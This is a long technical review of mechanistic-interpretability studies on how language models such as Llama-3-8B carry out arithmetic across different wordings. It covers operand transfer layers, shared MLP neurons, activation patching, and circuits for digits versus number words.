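| The sum of A and B is | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| What is the sum of A and B? Answer: | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| If you add A to B, you will get | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have | 0.998 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
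| a = A; b = B; print(a + b) # should print | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The full model can do all six. It gets 962 of 1,000 sums in symbols right, and the pared-down model still gets about 822 of those right. The full model gets 998 of 1,000 word problems right, but the pared-down model gets only about 5 of those right.

In the pared-down model, the last token has to read both numbers directly from the number tokens. The numbers can't travel through the tokens for "?" and "Answer", because those tokens hold only averages up to layer 14 and cannot read any numbers afterwards. This restriction doesn't reduce the number of correct answers. The intact model may also use the indirect route, but that route isn't necessary.

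The test shows only that the transfer happens in the same layers for symbols and questions. It leaves all 32 heads in each transfer layer and all the MLPs available, so it would give the same result even if symbols and questions used different heads in layers 15 and 16, or different neurons after them.

### Why symbols score lower than questions

Surprisingly, the plainest wording loses 15 per cent of its correct answers while the question loses none. The cause is probably the format of the prompt, because the intact model shows a similar pattern. Llama-3-8B gets 99.4 per cent of three-number additions right but only 96.2 per cent of two-number ones, although longer sums should be harder. The gap is much larger for subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 95.6 per cent right on A − B − C but only 51.8 per cent on A − B.

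The two-number template, "A+B=", has no spaces, so the model predicts the answer from the "=". The three-number template has spaces around the signs and ends in a separate space token, as do all the prompts in words and code. (One caption in the paper attributes the spaces to the two-number template, but the token lists show them in the three-number one.) A space is a reasonable continuation after "=", so it may take some probability from the correct number, whereas hardly anything but a number makes sense after "= ". If the correct number leads by less in the unspaced prompt, the slight loss of precision from averaging would be more likely to change the top prediction.

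Other results only partly fit this explanation. With the spaces, the pared-down Llama-3-8B keeps at least 94 per cent of the correct answers on three of the four types of three-number sum. The exception is A − B + C, where it keeps 31 per cent, but the full model is right only 30 per cent of the time on those sums. Without the spaces, it keeps 71 per cent for multiplication, 85 per cent for addition and 89 per cent for division, but 99 per cent for subtraction, so the missing space can't be the whole cause. The researchers also developed the schedule on the spaced template, and it may suit unspaced prompts less well.

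Testing "20 + 40 = ", with the spaces, would be an easy check. If faithfulness rose to nearly 1, tokenization would explain the gap between symbols and questions. Without this test, the score of 0.854 is weak evidence that numbers reach the answer position differently in symbolic prompts than in questions.

### Why word problems and code fail

The collapse on word problems and code may occur because the numbers take a different path to the answer position, arriving in other layers or from other tokens. Another possible reason is that the model has to process the text in its early layers and the averaging destroys that processing.

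Evidence from unrestricted models makes it unlikely that wording changes when the numbers reach the answer position. In Cheng and colleagues' short word problems, the numbers reach that position in Llama-3-8B around layers 15 and 16, as they do when the problem is written in symbols. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, found a similarly brief transfer in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, on longer school problems that take several steps. They ran the model on two versions of a problem that differed only in their numbers and copied internal values at the answer position from one run into the other. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete transfer), copying the whole vector had an effect of 0.12 at layer 39 and 0.48 at layer 40. Copying only the attention output had an effect of 0.32 at layer 40 and none immediately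 afterwards. Layer 40 is halfway up the model, as layers 15 and 16 are in Llama-3-8B. The transfer comes later in Gemma-2-9B (layer 32 of 42) and Qwen-2.5-14B (layer 37 of 48).

Qu and Gomes show that attention is essential in the early layers, before the numbers reach the answer position. They identified 297 heads in layers 23 to 36 of Llama-3.3-70B and switched them off on problems that the model normally solves by writing out its steps. Accuracy fell from 1 to 0.02, while switching off as many random heads in other layers left it at 0.98. In 91 per cent of the failures they sampled, the model had read the problem correctly but applied the wrong operations or left some out. At the same relative depth in Llama-3-8B, these heads would be in about layers 9 to 14, all of which the pared-down model replaces with averages.

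If the averaging varied only the numbers, as Mamidanna and colleagues describe, every prompt in the average contained the same story about John and Jane. The average should then preserve whatever the model had worked out from the story, including the need to add. It erases information about a particular number that has moved to another token before layer 15. In "John has 20 cookies", for example, the model might copy the 20 to "cookies" and later move it from there to the last token. This is clearer in Python, because "print(a + b)" contains no numbers. The model may look up the values of a and b there early on, then move them to the last token. The wordings that survive the averaging have no nouns or variables to which the model could copy a number in this way.

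This explanation combines the two possibilities, since an early step that copies a number to another token also changes where the last token has to read it. Nobody has tested it yet. Mamidanna and colleagues report only the complete set of restrictions for word problems and code. Adding them one at a time would show which does the damage:

- If averaging over layers 0 to 14 ruins the answer but averaging over layers 0 to 9 doesn't, the model needs to exchange information about the numbers in layers 10 to 14.
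- If averaging is harmless and the model fails only when the other tokens can't read one another from layer 15 on, the numbers pass through an intermediate token at that stage.
- If the model fails only when the last token can't look back after layer 16, some information arrives later than it does for a question.

The pared-down model may collapse because the right numbers never reach the calculation stage, so the collapse isn't evidence that the stage itself differs. The model still has the later MLPs, but they can't produce 60 without the 20 and the 40. In the intact model, the calculation also happens at the same depth for all these wordings. Naganna and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each wording to read the answer from the last token's vector. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy first exceeded 50 per cent at layer 19 for symbols, word problems and code. The three wordings also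 matched in Llama-3.2-3B (layer 18) and Llama-3.2-1B (layer 14). Matching depths don't prove that the same parts do the calculation, though Naganna and colleagues also report a shared set of late neurons.

### Weaker results in older models

The clean division into stages is partly a feature of Llama. Mamidanna and colleagues also looked for a pared-down model in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, two older open models that solve only 58 and 56 per cent of the two-number additions. Averaging could cover only about the first 11 layers before performance suffered badly, and the transfer took longer:

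| Model | Layers of averaging | Layers of transfer | Correct additions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 2 | 0.854 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9 | 7 | 0.620 |
| GPT-J | 9 | 8 | 0.647 |

In the older models too, faithfulness declined gradually as the restrictions tightened, with no sharp boundary. For GPT-J, the longer transfer agrees with the earlier three-step account, in which attention brings in the operands over eight layers. The score counts only sums that the full model gets right, so the pared-down GPT-J still answers about 36 per cent of all the additions correctly (0.559 × 0.647).

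Baeumel and colleagues saw signs that some numbers didn't reach the answer position in GPT-NeoX-20B, another older model. It solved at most 12 per cent of their sums with three numbers. In 62 per cent of these prompts, no more than one of the numbers became the top prediction after an attention layer. This doesn't prove that the others failed to arrive, because a number can be present without becoming the top prediction. But it does suggest that a model can fail at a sum because the numbers don't all reach the answer position, however well its calculation stage can add.

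The comparison of six wordings covers only Llama-3-8B. Extending it to Qwen or Gemma would require new versions of both tools, because those models split numbers into single digits, so each operand occupies several positions.

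## Whether the same neurons form the sum in every wording

Once the numbers reach the answer position, the later MLPs have to turn them into a sum. Naganna and colleagues looked for the neurons that do this in three Llama models, with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. They compared additions written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They did not include plain questions such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?", though word problems differ from symbols more than such questions do.

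### Finding the important neurons

For each wording and each of the four basic operations, the researchers took 200 problems that the model answers correctly, chosen to cover as many different answers as possible. They used 100 to find the neurons and kept 100 for testing. They searched only at the answer position, and in Llama-3-8B they searched only layer 16 and later.

They used their classifiers to help choose this region. The classifiers could first identify the answer at layer 19 in every wording, and their accuracy peaked at layer 29, at 92 per cent for symbols, 93 for word problems and 97 for code. To find out whether the answer also takes the same form in each wording, one would have to train a classifier on symbols and test it on word problems.

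In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and Sachan ran a related test on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They trained classifiers on bare sums such as "327+471" to detect when the model was about to make a mistake. The same classifiers were over 80 per cent accurate on equations the model wrote while solving word problems step by step, although those equations were still written in symbols.

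To rank the neurons, Naganna and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different problem and measured the effect on two answers:

effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

Here r is the right answer and r′ is the answer to the other problem. P is an answer's probability before the replacement, and P\* is its probability afterward. If the replacement lowers the probability of 60 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 43 from 0.01 to 0.02, the effect is ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75.

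To pick candidates, the researchers estimated each neuron's effect using gradients, then ranked neurons by their average effect plus one standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation favours neurons that matter a lot for some sums and little for others, although the researchers say it favours consistent effects. Heuristic neurons fit this description because they respond only to sums that match their pattern. For the final ranking, the researchers measured effects by exact patching, used the average alone and kept 200 neurons per layer.

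### How many neurons the wordings share

In Llama-3-8B, 784 neurons are important for addition in all three wordings. Each wording's list has 3,200 neurons, 200 from each of 16 layers, so about a quarter of each list is common to all three. Random lists of that length would share less than one neuron on average. The three-way overlap (neurons in all three lists divided by neurons in any list) is between 0.10 and 0.18, depending on how many neurons appear in exactly two lists.

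The overlap is highest when the lists contain only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and falls as the lists get longer. Chance alone would produce the opposite trend, because longer lists share more neurons by accident. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model has a small core of neurons shared across wordings, while neurons further down the ranking are increasingly specific to one wording.

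The core is well supported, but the lists may agree less as they get longer because neurons further down have smaller effects, which are harder to rank reliably from 100 problems. Two lists made from different symbolic sums would probably show the same decline. The study compares lists only across wordings, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the wording. Some disagreement is likely even within one wording, since Rai and colleagues found it between two halves of one dataset.

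### Keeping and removing the shared neurons

To test whether the shared neurons are enough to produce the answer, the researchers kept only those neurons in the later MLPs and replaced the other neurons' activations with averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the full model at roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed more neurons to reach a given level of faithfulness. When the researchers instead removed only the shared neurons, faithfulness dropped quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

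The shared neurons' success in the first test is the better evidence that the wordings use a common mechanism. They could easily have been insufficient on their own if each wording also depended on neurons the others didn't use. The removal result is less informative because a neuron counts as shared only if it is important in all three wordings, so removing it should harm all three.

The faithfulness score is lenient, however, because it only compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit. If the right answer, 60, has a logit of 18 and 50 has a logit of 20, the ratio is 0.9 even though the model answers wrongly. A score of zero also corresponds to a model with every attention head and MLP ablated, whereas the tested model keeps all its attention heads and its first 16 layers, so it could score above zero without any of the later neurons. Comparing the shared neurons with random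 ones is more useful than the score itself, and the shared neurons did better in every wording and operation.

Some of these neurons may not do any adding. The search covers layers 16 to 31, but the answer is already readable at layer 19. If the model has formed a complete sum by then, as the helix account suggests, many of the later neurons may only convert that sum into scores for answer tokens. Different wordings could then use different neurons to add but the same ones to produce the output. If the answer instead builds up from many small rules, as Nikankin and colleagues argue, adding and producing the output are not clearly separate steps. Repeating the tests on layers 16 to 19 alone would help distinguish these possibilities.

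### Whether the shared neurons follow the same rules

A neuron could be important in two wordings but respond to different features of the sum in each. To check this, Naganna and colleagues gave each shared neuron labels for the numerical patterns it follows, separately for each wording. A neuron can have several labels. These are the most common kinds for addition in Llama-3-8B:

| Pattern | Symbols | Word problems | Code |
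|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of the result | 808 | 758 | 800 |
| Remainder of the result | 596 | 558 | 606 |
| Range of the result | 387 | 411 | 389 |
| Digits of an operand | 222 | 292 | 226 |
| Range of an operand | 167 | 175 | 96 |

The researchers report that 53.9 per cent of the neurons belong to exactly the same families of patterns in all three wordings. This percentage fits only the 594 neurons that received a label. It corresponds to 320 neurons, or about 41 per cent of all 784 shared neurons. Addition shows the closest match of the four operations, and the figure for the other three is between 20 and 25 per cent.

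Requiring an exact match is strict, because one extra label breaks it. Suppose a neuron follows the digits and the remainder of the result when the problem is written in symbols, and also the range of an operand when it is written in code. The two wordings then share two of three families, a similarity of 0.67. By this measure, the average similarity between two wordings is 0.83 for addition. The study's own significance test gives 0.70 for what appears to be the same quantity. The two figures differ most for addition and division, which have the most unlabelled neurons, so the calculations may treat those neurons differently. Even 0.70 is far above the 0.32 that the researchers obtained by shuffling the labels among the neurons.

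Part of this agreement is built into the method, which comes from Nikankin and colleagues. To test whether a neuron follows a pattern in the result, the method multiplies the neuron's activation on each sum by how much its output vector favours the right answer, then checks whether the sums with the highest products fit the pattern. The output vector is a fixed part of the model, so it is the same in every wording. If it strongly favours numbers that end in 5, the neuron is likely to be labelled as following that ending in any wording where it is active on a wide range of sums.

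Shuffling labels among neurons doesn't correct for this, because it gives each neuron labels that belong to another neuron's output vector. A fairer baseline would keep each neuron's output vector and shuffle its activations across sums. Labels for operands depend only on the activations, so they are a better test of whether a neuron behaves the same way in each wording. They also vary more between wordings. Word problems have nearly twice as many labels for the range of an operand as code does, while the counts for each kind of result pattern differ by less than 10 per cent.

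Another experiment by Nikankin and colleagues suggests a test that doesn't rely on comparing labels. For each symbolic problem, they removed neurons whose rules applied to it, which lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with other rules. One could choose neurons by the rules they follow on symbolic problems, then remove them while the model solves a word problem with the same numbers. If accuracy fell by about as much as it does on the symbolic problem, the neurons would be doing the same job in both.

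### Repairing a failed sum

Naganna and colleagues also investigated why a model solves a problem in one wording and fails in another. They collected cases in which Llama-3-8B failed a problem written in symbols but solved it when the same numbers appeared in a word problem or in code, with up to 600 cases for each direction of transfer. They then reran the symbolic prompt with the shared neurons set to their activations from the successful run.

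Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. When the activations came from word problems, it corrected 80 to 85 per cent of the failures in multiplication and about 90 per cent in division. When they came from code, the results for division varied more and got worse as the number of neurons increased. The researchers suggest that the larger sets included neurons whose activity is specific to code. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

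They conclude that most failures happen because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, rather than because the model uses a different circuit. The experiment doesn't establish this, because both runs contain the same numbers and so have the same right answer.

Suppose the model answers 50 to "20 + 40 =" but 60 to a word problem about 20 and 40. In the word problem, the shared neurons already favour 60. One may raise the scores of numbers between 55 and 65, and another those of numbers that end in 0. Copying their activations into the symbolic run gives 60 the same support there. This could correct the answer whatever caused the mistake:

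- Attention may have brought the wrong number to the answer position, or a weak signal for the right one.
- The right numbers may have arrived, but the shared neurons may have responded too weakly.
- Other neurons, used only for symbols, may have pushed the model towards 50.

Only the second case clearly fits the researchers' conclusion. The first is a fault in reading the problem, and the third involves the kind of separate mechanism they want to rule out. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this difficulty with patching in general. An activation copied from a successful run reflects everything that went right in the earlier layers, so copying it can restore the answer without repairing the part that failed.

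### What a different pair of numbers would show

The study's methods include a control in which the copied activations come from a problem with different numbers. The discussion of the results, however, compares only the original procedure and the random neurons. For example, the researchers could copy activations from a word problem about 31 and 25 into the failed run on "20 + 40 =". There are three main possibilities:

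| Answer after copying | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 56 | The copied neurons supplied the answer to the word problem |
| 60 | They helped the model add the numbers in the symbolic prompt |
| 50 or another number | They did not correct the mistake, for reasons the test does not identify |

The researchers planned to measure how often the model answers the symbolic prompt correctly, with 60. A low rate would rule out the possibility that activations from any successful run help, for instance by making numbers more likely than other tokens. But it wouldn't support their explanation over the simpler one that the neurons supply the answer. If neurons respond to particular results, the right state for 20 + 40 is one that favours 60, so activations from 31 + 25 should fail to correct the mistake under both explanations. Counting how often the model answers 56, the sum of 31 and 25, would be more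 useful.

A donor problem with different numbers but the same sum, such as 25 + 35, would also help. Stolfo and colleagues used such pairs to separate the parts that hold operands from those that hold the result. If 25 + 35 corrected as many failures as 20 + 40, the copied activations would need to contain only the result to correct them. The experimenter could copy only activations from before layer 19, where the answer is not yet easy to read. Neither test would show where the original mistake arose, so the experimenter would also need to check whether the operands had reached the answer position in the failed runs.

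Research on arithmetic errors gives some evidence that the mechanism partly works even when the answer is wrong. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the first digit of the correct sum from Gemma's vectors at the "=" sign. Gemma got half of the problems wrong, yet the best classifiers were more than 90 per cent accurate in the later layers. These classifiers must therefore have predicted the right digit for at least about 80 per cent of the problems Gemma got wrong.

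The classifiers probably hadn't learned to add the operands themselves, because the operands were readable as early as layer 5, while the digit became readable only much later. Sun and colleagues think the vectors contain partial, noisy information about the correct result that the model doesn't fully use. Some of the failures that Naganna and colleagues corrected may be of this kind, with the right sum present but too weak to determine the answer. The Gemma experiment doesn't compare wordings, though, so it can't explain why the same numbers cause a failure in symbols but not in words.

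### Whether the result extends to other models and harder problems

The neuron search used only problems that the model had solved, so it may have missed mechanisms that operate when the model fails. This is a minor limitation for addition, since each model solved at least 20,000 problems in every wording. In multiplication, the search left out a substantial share of Llama-3-8B's behaviour, since the model solved 75 per cent of the available problems in symbols, 65 per cent as word problems and 97 per cent in code.

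A greater concern is that all three models belong to the Llama family. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made small changes to school maths problems, such as replacing a name or writing "$5" as "5 dollars", and found large differences between model families. For each model, they took 60 problems that it solved only in the original version. They then copied vectors from the original into the changed version, one layer at a time, at the tokens where the two differed. This restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 problems for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B.

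The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Han and colleagues used longer problems, let the models write out their steps, and copied whole vectors instead of selected neurons. Still, failures in Llama may be unusually easy to correct. Setting the output of a single MLP to zero also restored the right answer in 46 of the 60 Llama cases, for at least one choice of layer. Evidently, an intervention can correct a mistake without supplying anything that was missing. This probably doesn't explain the repairs by Naganna and colleagues, since copying random neurons had almost no effect, but it is a reason to repeat their experiment in Mistral and Qwen.

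### Shared neurons and different routes

The finding of shared neurons is consistent with the pared-down model's failure on word problems and code, because the two experiments removed different parts of the model. Mamidanna and colleagues restricted how the numbers reach the answer position, while Naganna and colleagues left all attention in place and removed most of the later neurons. The model can therefore need extra steps to move a word problem's numbers to the answer position and still use the same neurons once they arrive.

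The timing fits this explanation, since in Cheng and colleagues' word problems the operands arrive by layer 16, where the search for shared neurons began. Nikankin and colleagues compared text with images and similarly found the main difference in how the models read the data.

Together, these results suggest that the model reads the wordings differently but shares a calculation between them, rather than using a completely separate mechanism for each. They don't show that the whole later part of the model works the same way for every wording. About three quarters of the important neurons for each wording are missing from at least one of the other lists, and the experiments did not alter the later attention heads, which may also contribute to the answer. In symbolic sums, Mamidanna and colleagues found two late heads in Llama-3-8B, in layers 26 and 28, whose outputs consistently favoured the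 correct result.

Plain questions would allow a stricter test, because the pared-down model still solves every addition that the full model solves in that wording. An experimenter could combine both restrictions, letting attention bring in the numbers only in layers 15 and 16 and keeping only the shared neurons after that. If the model still added correctly when the problems were written in symbols and as plain questions, the same small set of late neurons would be enough for both wordings, without later attention.

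## Whether numbers written as words use the same circuit

The experiments so far mostly used digits. To complete "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" with "sixty-six", a model has to read number words, add, and write a number word. Only the addition is also needed for "44 + 22 =". De Varda and colleagues compared the circuits for digits and number words and found low overlap and frequent failures, while Kisako and colleagues found similar circuits that can largely replace each other.

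### Less overlap, lower accuracy

De Varda and colleagues tested 13 base models, which have had no further training as assistants, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The 2,000 problems were additions and subtractions of two or three numbers, each with two or three digits, and half required a carry. They gave each model every problem in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, always after one solved example in the same format.

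Most circuit searches look for parts that favour the right answer. If a model is usually wrong in Italian, such a search finds parts that could have produced the right answer, not the parts behind the answer it gave. De Varda and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers:

1. Give the model a problem, such as 44 + 22, and a version with the signs flipped, 44 − 22. Record its answer to each, right or wrong.
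2. For any prompt z, measure how strongly the model prefers its answer to the original: m(z) = log P(answer to original | z) − log P(answer to flipped | z).
3. Rescale this preference to 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the flipped one: M(z) = (m(z) − m(flipped)) / (m(original) − m(flipped)).
4. Use attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron at the answer position contributes to M. Average over all problems and keep the top 1 per cent of neurons.

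Suppose m is 6 on the original prompt and −4 on the flipped one. If replacing a neuron's value in the flipped run with its value from the original run raises m from −4 to −3, the neuron scores 0.1. Rescaling makes the scores comparable between formats even when the model is less confident in one of them. The researchers left out problems on which the model gave the same answer to both versions, so the circuits don't cover cases where it ignored the operation.

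| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Neurons in common | Correlation of overlap with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% | 0.47 |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit shares far more neurons with the digit circuit than expected by chance. The study does not compare circuits found on two different sets of sums written in digits, so it is unclear how much overlap to expect when the format stays the same.

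The last column compares the models with one another. Models whose English circuit overlaps more with their digit circuit tend to be more accurate in English, and the same is true for Spanish. The Italian correlation is not statistically significant. With only 13 models, it is hard to rule out that better training raises both overlap and accuracy in some of them.

### The digit circuit on individual problems

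Even a model that usually fails when numbers are written as words gets some of these problems right. To see whether it uses the digit circuit on those, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of that circuit's neurons for each problem. This total, which they call the loading, estimates how much the model's answer in words depends on the neurons that matter most for digits.

Correctly solved problems had a higher loading than incorrectly solved ones in every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. The correlation was positive and significant in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian.

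These correlations are moderate because the model almost always answers wrongly when the loading is low, but still often fails when it is high, even though a right answer is then more likely. This makes sense if the digit circuit does the adding, because its neurons can only add the numbers that reach them. If the model represents "forty-four" as 40, the sum will be wrong however well the circuit adds, and a model that computes the right sum may still write the wrong word.

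Loading relies on gradient estimates, so the researchers also replaced the neurons' values directly. For example, they ran the model on "forty-four minus twenty-two equals" but gave the digit circuit's neurons the values they had on the original prompt, "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". They measured how much of the model's preference for the original answer this restored. The restored share correlated positively with correctness in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and the correlation was significant in 32. Correlations were much weaker for random neurons, even with the same number replaced in each layer.

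The check confirms that the digit circuit affects answers in words, and that the effect is larger on problems the model solves. It doesn't test whether the circuit transfers, because the rest of the model stays intact and the inserted values come from a prompt in the same format.

In Llama-3.1-8B, loading explained 11.0 per cent of the variation in whether English answers were correct, about as much as the model's uncertainty over the next token (11.9 per cent). Uncertainty explained much more than loading in Spanish (20.4 per cent against 5.3) and Italian (11.1 against 6.0). Loading still added information in all three languages, and it did at least as well as two classifiers trained on digit problems to predict correctness.

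### Circuits that work in both forms

Kisako and colleagues used integrated gradients to score connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, as Rai and colleagues did for symbols and questions. Their prompts were "The answer to 2 * 12 + 3 = is" and "The answer to two times twelve plus three equals is". Each expression combined three numbers, none above 50, by addition, subtraction or multiplication. The researchers used 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for each task and kept the top 2.5 per cent of connections.

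Across their ten tasks, most circuits had little overlap, but the circuits for digits and number words had relatively much. The two circuits also transferred well. The last four columns show faithfulness:

| Model | Accuracy, digits and words | Digit circuit on digits | Word circuit on digits | Word circuit on words | Digit circuit on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0%, 85.2% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
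| Qwen3-8B | 90.8%, 77.2% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0%, 60.0% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2%, 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.6%, 41.2% | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

In most cases, a circuit found on digits does nearly as well on number words as the circuit found on words, and the same holds in reverse. The clearest exception is Gemma, where the word circuit scores only 0.26 on digits. The circuits' combined advantage on their own forms is between 0.02 and 0.10 for digits and words, compared with 0 for symbols and questions.

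This experiment also involves information about the operation, which the circuits for symbols and questions did not have to carry. Kisako and colleagues paired 2 * 12 + 3 with a different expression, such as 13 − 4 + 9, so both the numbers and the operations can differ. To score well, a circuit found on "*" and "+" has to pick up at least some of the same information from "times" and "plus", although it could gain part of its score from the numbers alone.

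Even on their own form, circuits with 2.5 per cent of the connections recover at most 61 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer, and the missing part could differ between digits and words. In Qwen3-8B, the broad separation between arithmetic and language tasks remained when the researchers repeated the analysis with 5 per cent of the connections, and again with the smallest circuit for each task that scored above 0.85 on that task.

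### Spelling out an expression without calculating it

The circuits for digits and words might be similar only because the expressions are similar. To check, Kisako and colleagues gave the models the same expressions but had them convert between digits and words instead of calculating. For example, the correct completion of "The spelled-out form of 2 * 12 + 3 is" was "two times twelve plus three". In a second task, the models converted words to digits.

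If the expression determined the circuit, calculating 2 * 12 + 3 and spelling it out should use much the same connections. The researchers found no marked overlap. These are the faithfulness scores:

| Model | Digit circuit on spelling | Spelling circuit on spelling | Spelling circuit on digit calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
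| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The digit circuit is clearly poor at spelling. The result in the other direction is less clear, because the spelling circuit reaches 61 to 85 per cent of the calculation circuit's own score on calculation. In Gemma, the spelling circuit scores 0.25 on digits, almost the same as the 0.26 scored by the circuit found on sums in number words. Transfer between digits and words is therefore better evidence of shared calculation in the Qwen models than in Gemma.

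Kisako and colleagues suggest that spelling needs fewer connections than the fixed cut-off allows, so the spelling circuit contains extra ones. When they trimmed that circuit in Qwen3-8B to the smallest one that scored above 0.85, it did worse on other tasks. Both tasks also require the model to read the first number, and a circuit that supplies even one correct operand may push the answer in the right direction.

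The spelling task is easier than it looks, because the main scores count only the first token of the answer. For "two times twelve plus three", that token is "two", so the model only has to convert the first number. The researchers therefore rescored Qwen3-8B on whole answers, which barely changed the results for sums in words. The spelling results were also broadly similar, except that the circuit for sums in words did worse on spelling, which makes the contrast between calculating and spelling somewhat sharper.

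The results for word problems are harder to interpret. The models solved only 11 to 37 per cent of the problems, which were variants of GSM8K questions. In every model, the word-problem circuit scored at least three quarters as high as the digit circuit on digit calculation. On word problems, the digit circuit scored 0.29 to 0.86, compared with 0.62 to 1.03 for the word problems' own circuits. But the spelling circuit, which was found using a task with no calculation, scored 0.26 to 0.80 on word problems, and in Llama it did better than the digit circuit (0.69 against 0.60). Much of this transfer may therefore come from reading numbers rather than calculating with them.

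### Why the two studies give different impressions

Both studies test Llama-3.1-8B. When the numbers are written in digits, it solves about 97 per cent of de Varda and colleagues' problems and 96 per cent of Kisako and colleagues'. When they are written in English words, it solves at most 38 per cent of de Varda and colleagues' problems but 85 per cent of Kisako and colleagues'. This difference is probably partly due to the size of the numbers, since a three-digit number takes many more tokens in words than a number up to 50.

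Scoring also contributes to the gap. Kisako and colleagues check only the first token, so "twenty" can be marked correct when the answer is "twenty-seven". Llama's tokenizer represents the digits 27 as a single token, so checking the first token checks the whole answer. De Varda and colleagues require the complete answer in every format.

The two methods also explain different answers when the model is wrong. Suppose the right answer is "twenty-seven", the answer to the corrupted prompt is "eighteen", and the model says "thirty". Kisako and colleagues' method finds the connections that make "twenty" more likely than "eighteen", while de Varda and colleagues' finds the neurons that led to "thirty". The first kind of circuit can look the same in digits and words even if the model often fails in words. This may happen in Qwen3-1.7B, where accuracy drops from 82 to 45 per cent but the digit circuit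 keeps 88 per cent of the word circuit's score on words.

The overlap also depends on whether a study compares neurons or connections. Kisako and colleagues treat each MLP block as one node, so the connections may match even if digits and words activate different neurons. The circuits also differ in size (1 per cent of neurons and 2.5 per cent of connections), which adds to the difference in results because Naganna and colleagues found that overlap between wordings depends on circuit size.

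Low overlap doesn't rule out transfer, as the circuits for symbols and questions showed. De Varda and colleagues did not run the model on number words with only the digit circuit's neurons active, so their overlap of 0.145 leaves open whether those neurons would be enough.

Some evidence of overlap comes from studying neurons instead of connections. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues report that arithmetic problems in different formats draw on the same neurons. They used nearly the same neuron-scoring method, but changed an operand instead of the sign and kept only problems that the model solved in both versions. They tested six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, which included sums in digits and in words, alongside logic, code, grammar and reasoning about people and objects.

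Their averages cover broad groups of tasks. Formal reasoning, for example, includes arithmetic, logic and code, so the figures don't isolate the difference between digits and words. The top 0.1 per cent of neurons for two tasks had an average overlap of 0.129 when the tasks were in the same group and 0.030 when they were in different groups. Interfering with the neurons for one formal reasoning task lowered accuracy on other formal reasoning tasks by 32.0 per cent and on tasks in other groups by 3.0 per cent. The results suggest that neuron sharing is easier to see in capable models on problems they solve.

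An older experiment had a similar result with much smaller numbers. Stolfo and colleagues compared digits with number words in GPT-J, using only the numbers from 1 to 20, which are single tokens in both forms. They ranked the 4,096 entries in the output of the MLP in layer 19, the layer where the MLP affected the answer most. Half of the top 400 entries were the same for digits and words, compared with 9.8 per cent expected by chance. Only 22 to 23 per cent were shared with a task in which the model had to repeat a number from the prompt. GPT-J added more accurately in words (95.5 per cent correct, against 69.3 in digits), probably because the sums in words had fewer possible answers.

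### Separating reading, adding and writing

Both comparisons change the prompt and the answer together. When two circuits differ, the difference could come from reading the operands, adding them or writing the result. The following set of prompts would separate these effects:

| Prompt | Answer | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 44 + 22, in digits: | 66 | – |
| forty-four plus twenty-two, in digits: | 66 | Reading |
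| 44 + 22, in words: | sixty-six | Writing |
| forty-four plus twenty-two, in words: | sixty-six | Both |

If the neurons differed only when the answer was in words, the model could still be adding in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that models encode numbers similarly whether they are written as digits or words. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons that are most active near a particular number, then compared each neuron's response to digits ("17") with its response to words ("seventeen"). In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two response curves had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70. The correlation for random neurons was 0.30 to 0.51, so part of the agreement is not specific to number neurons. In Qwen models, few of the neurons that responded most clearly to numbers were most active near a particular number.

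Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared the vectors for whole expressions. Those for "5+3" and "five plus three" were more alike than those for expressions that don't match, especially in the early and middle layers. Some similarity is expected, because the vectors for "5" and "five" are already close before the first layer. But "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six", which has the same value, than to expressions with other values.

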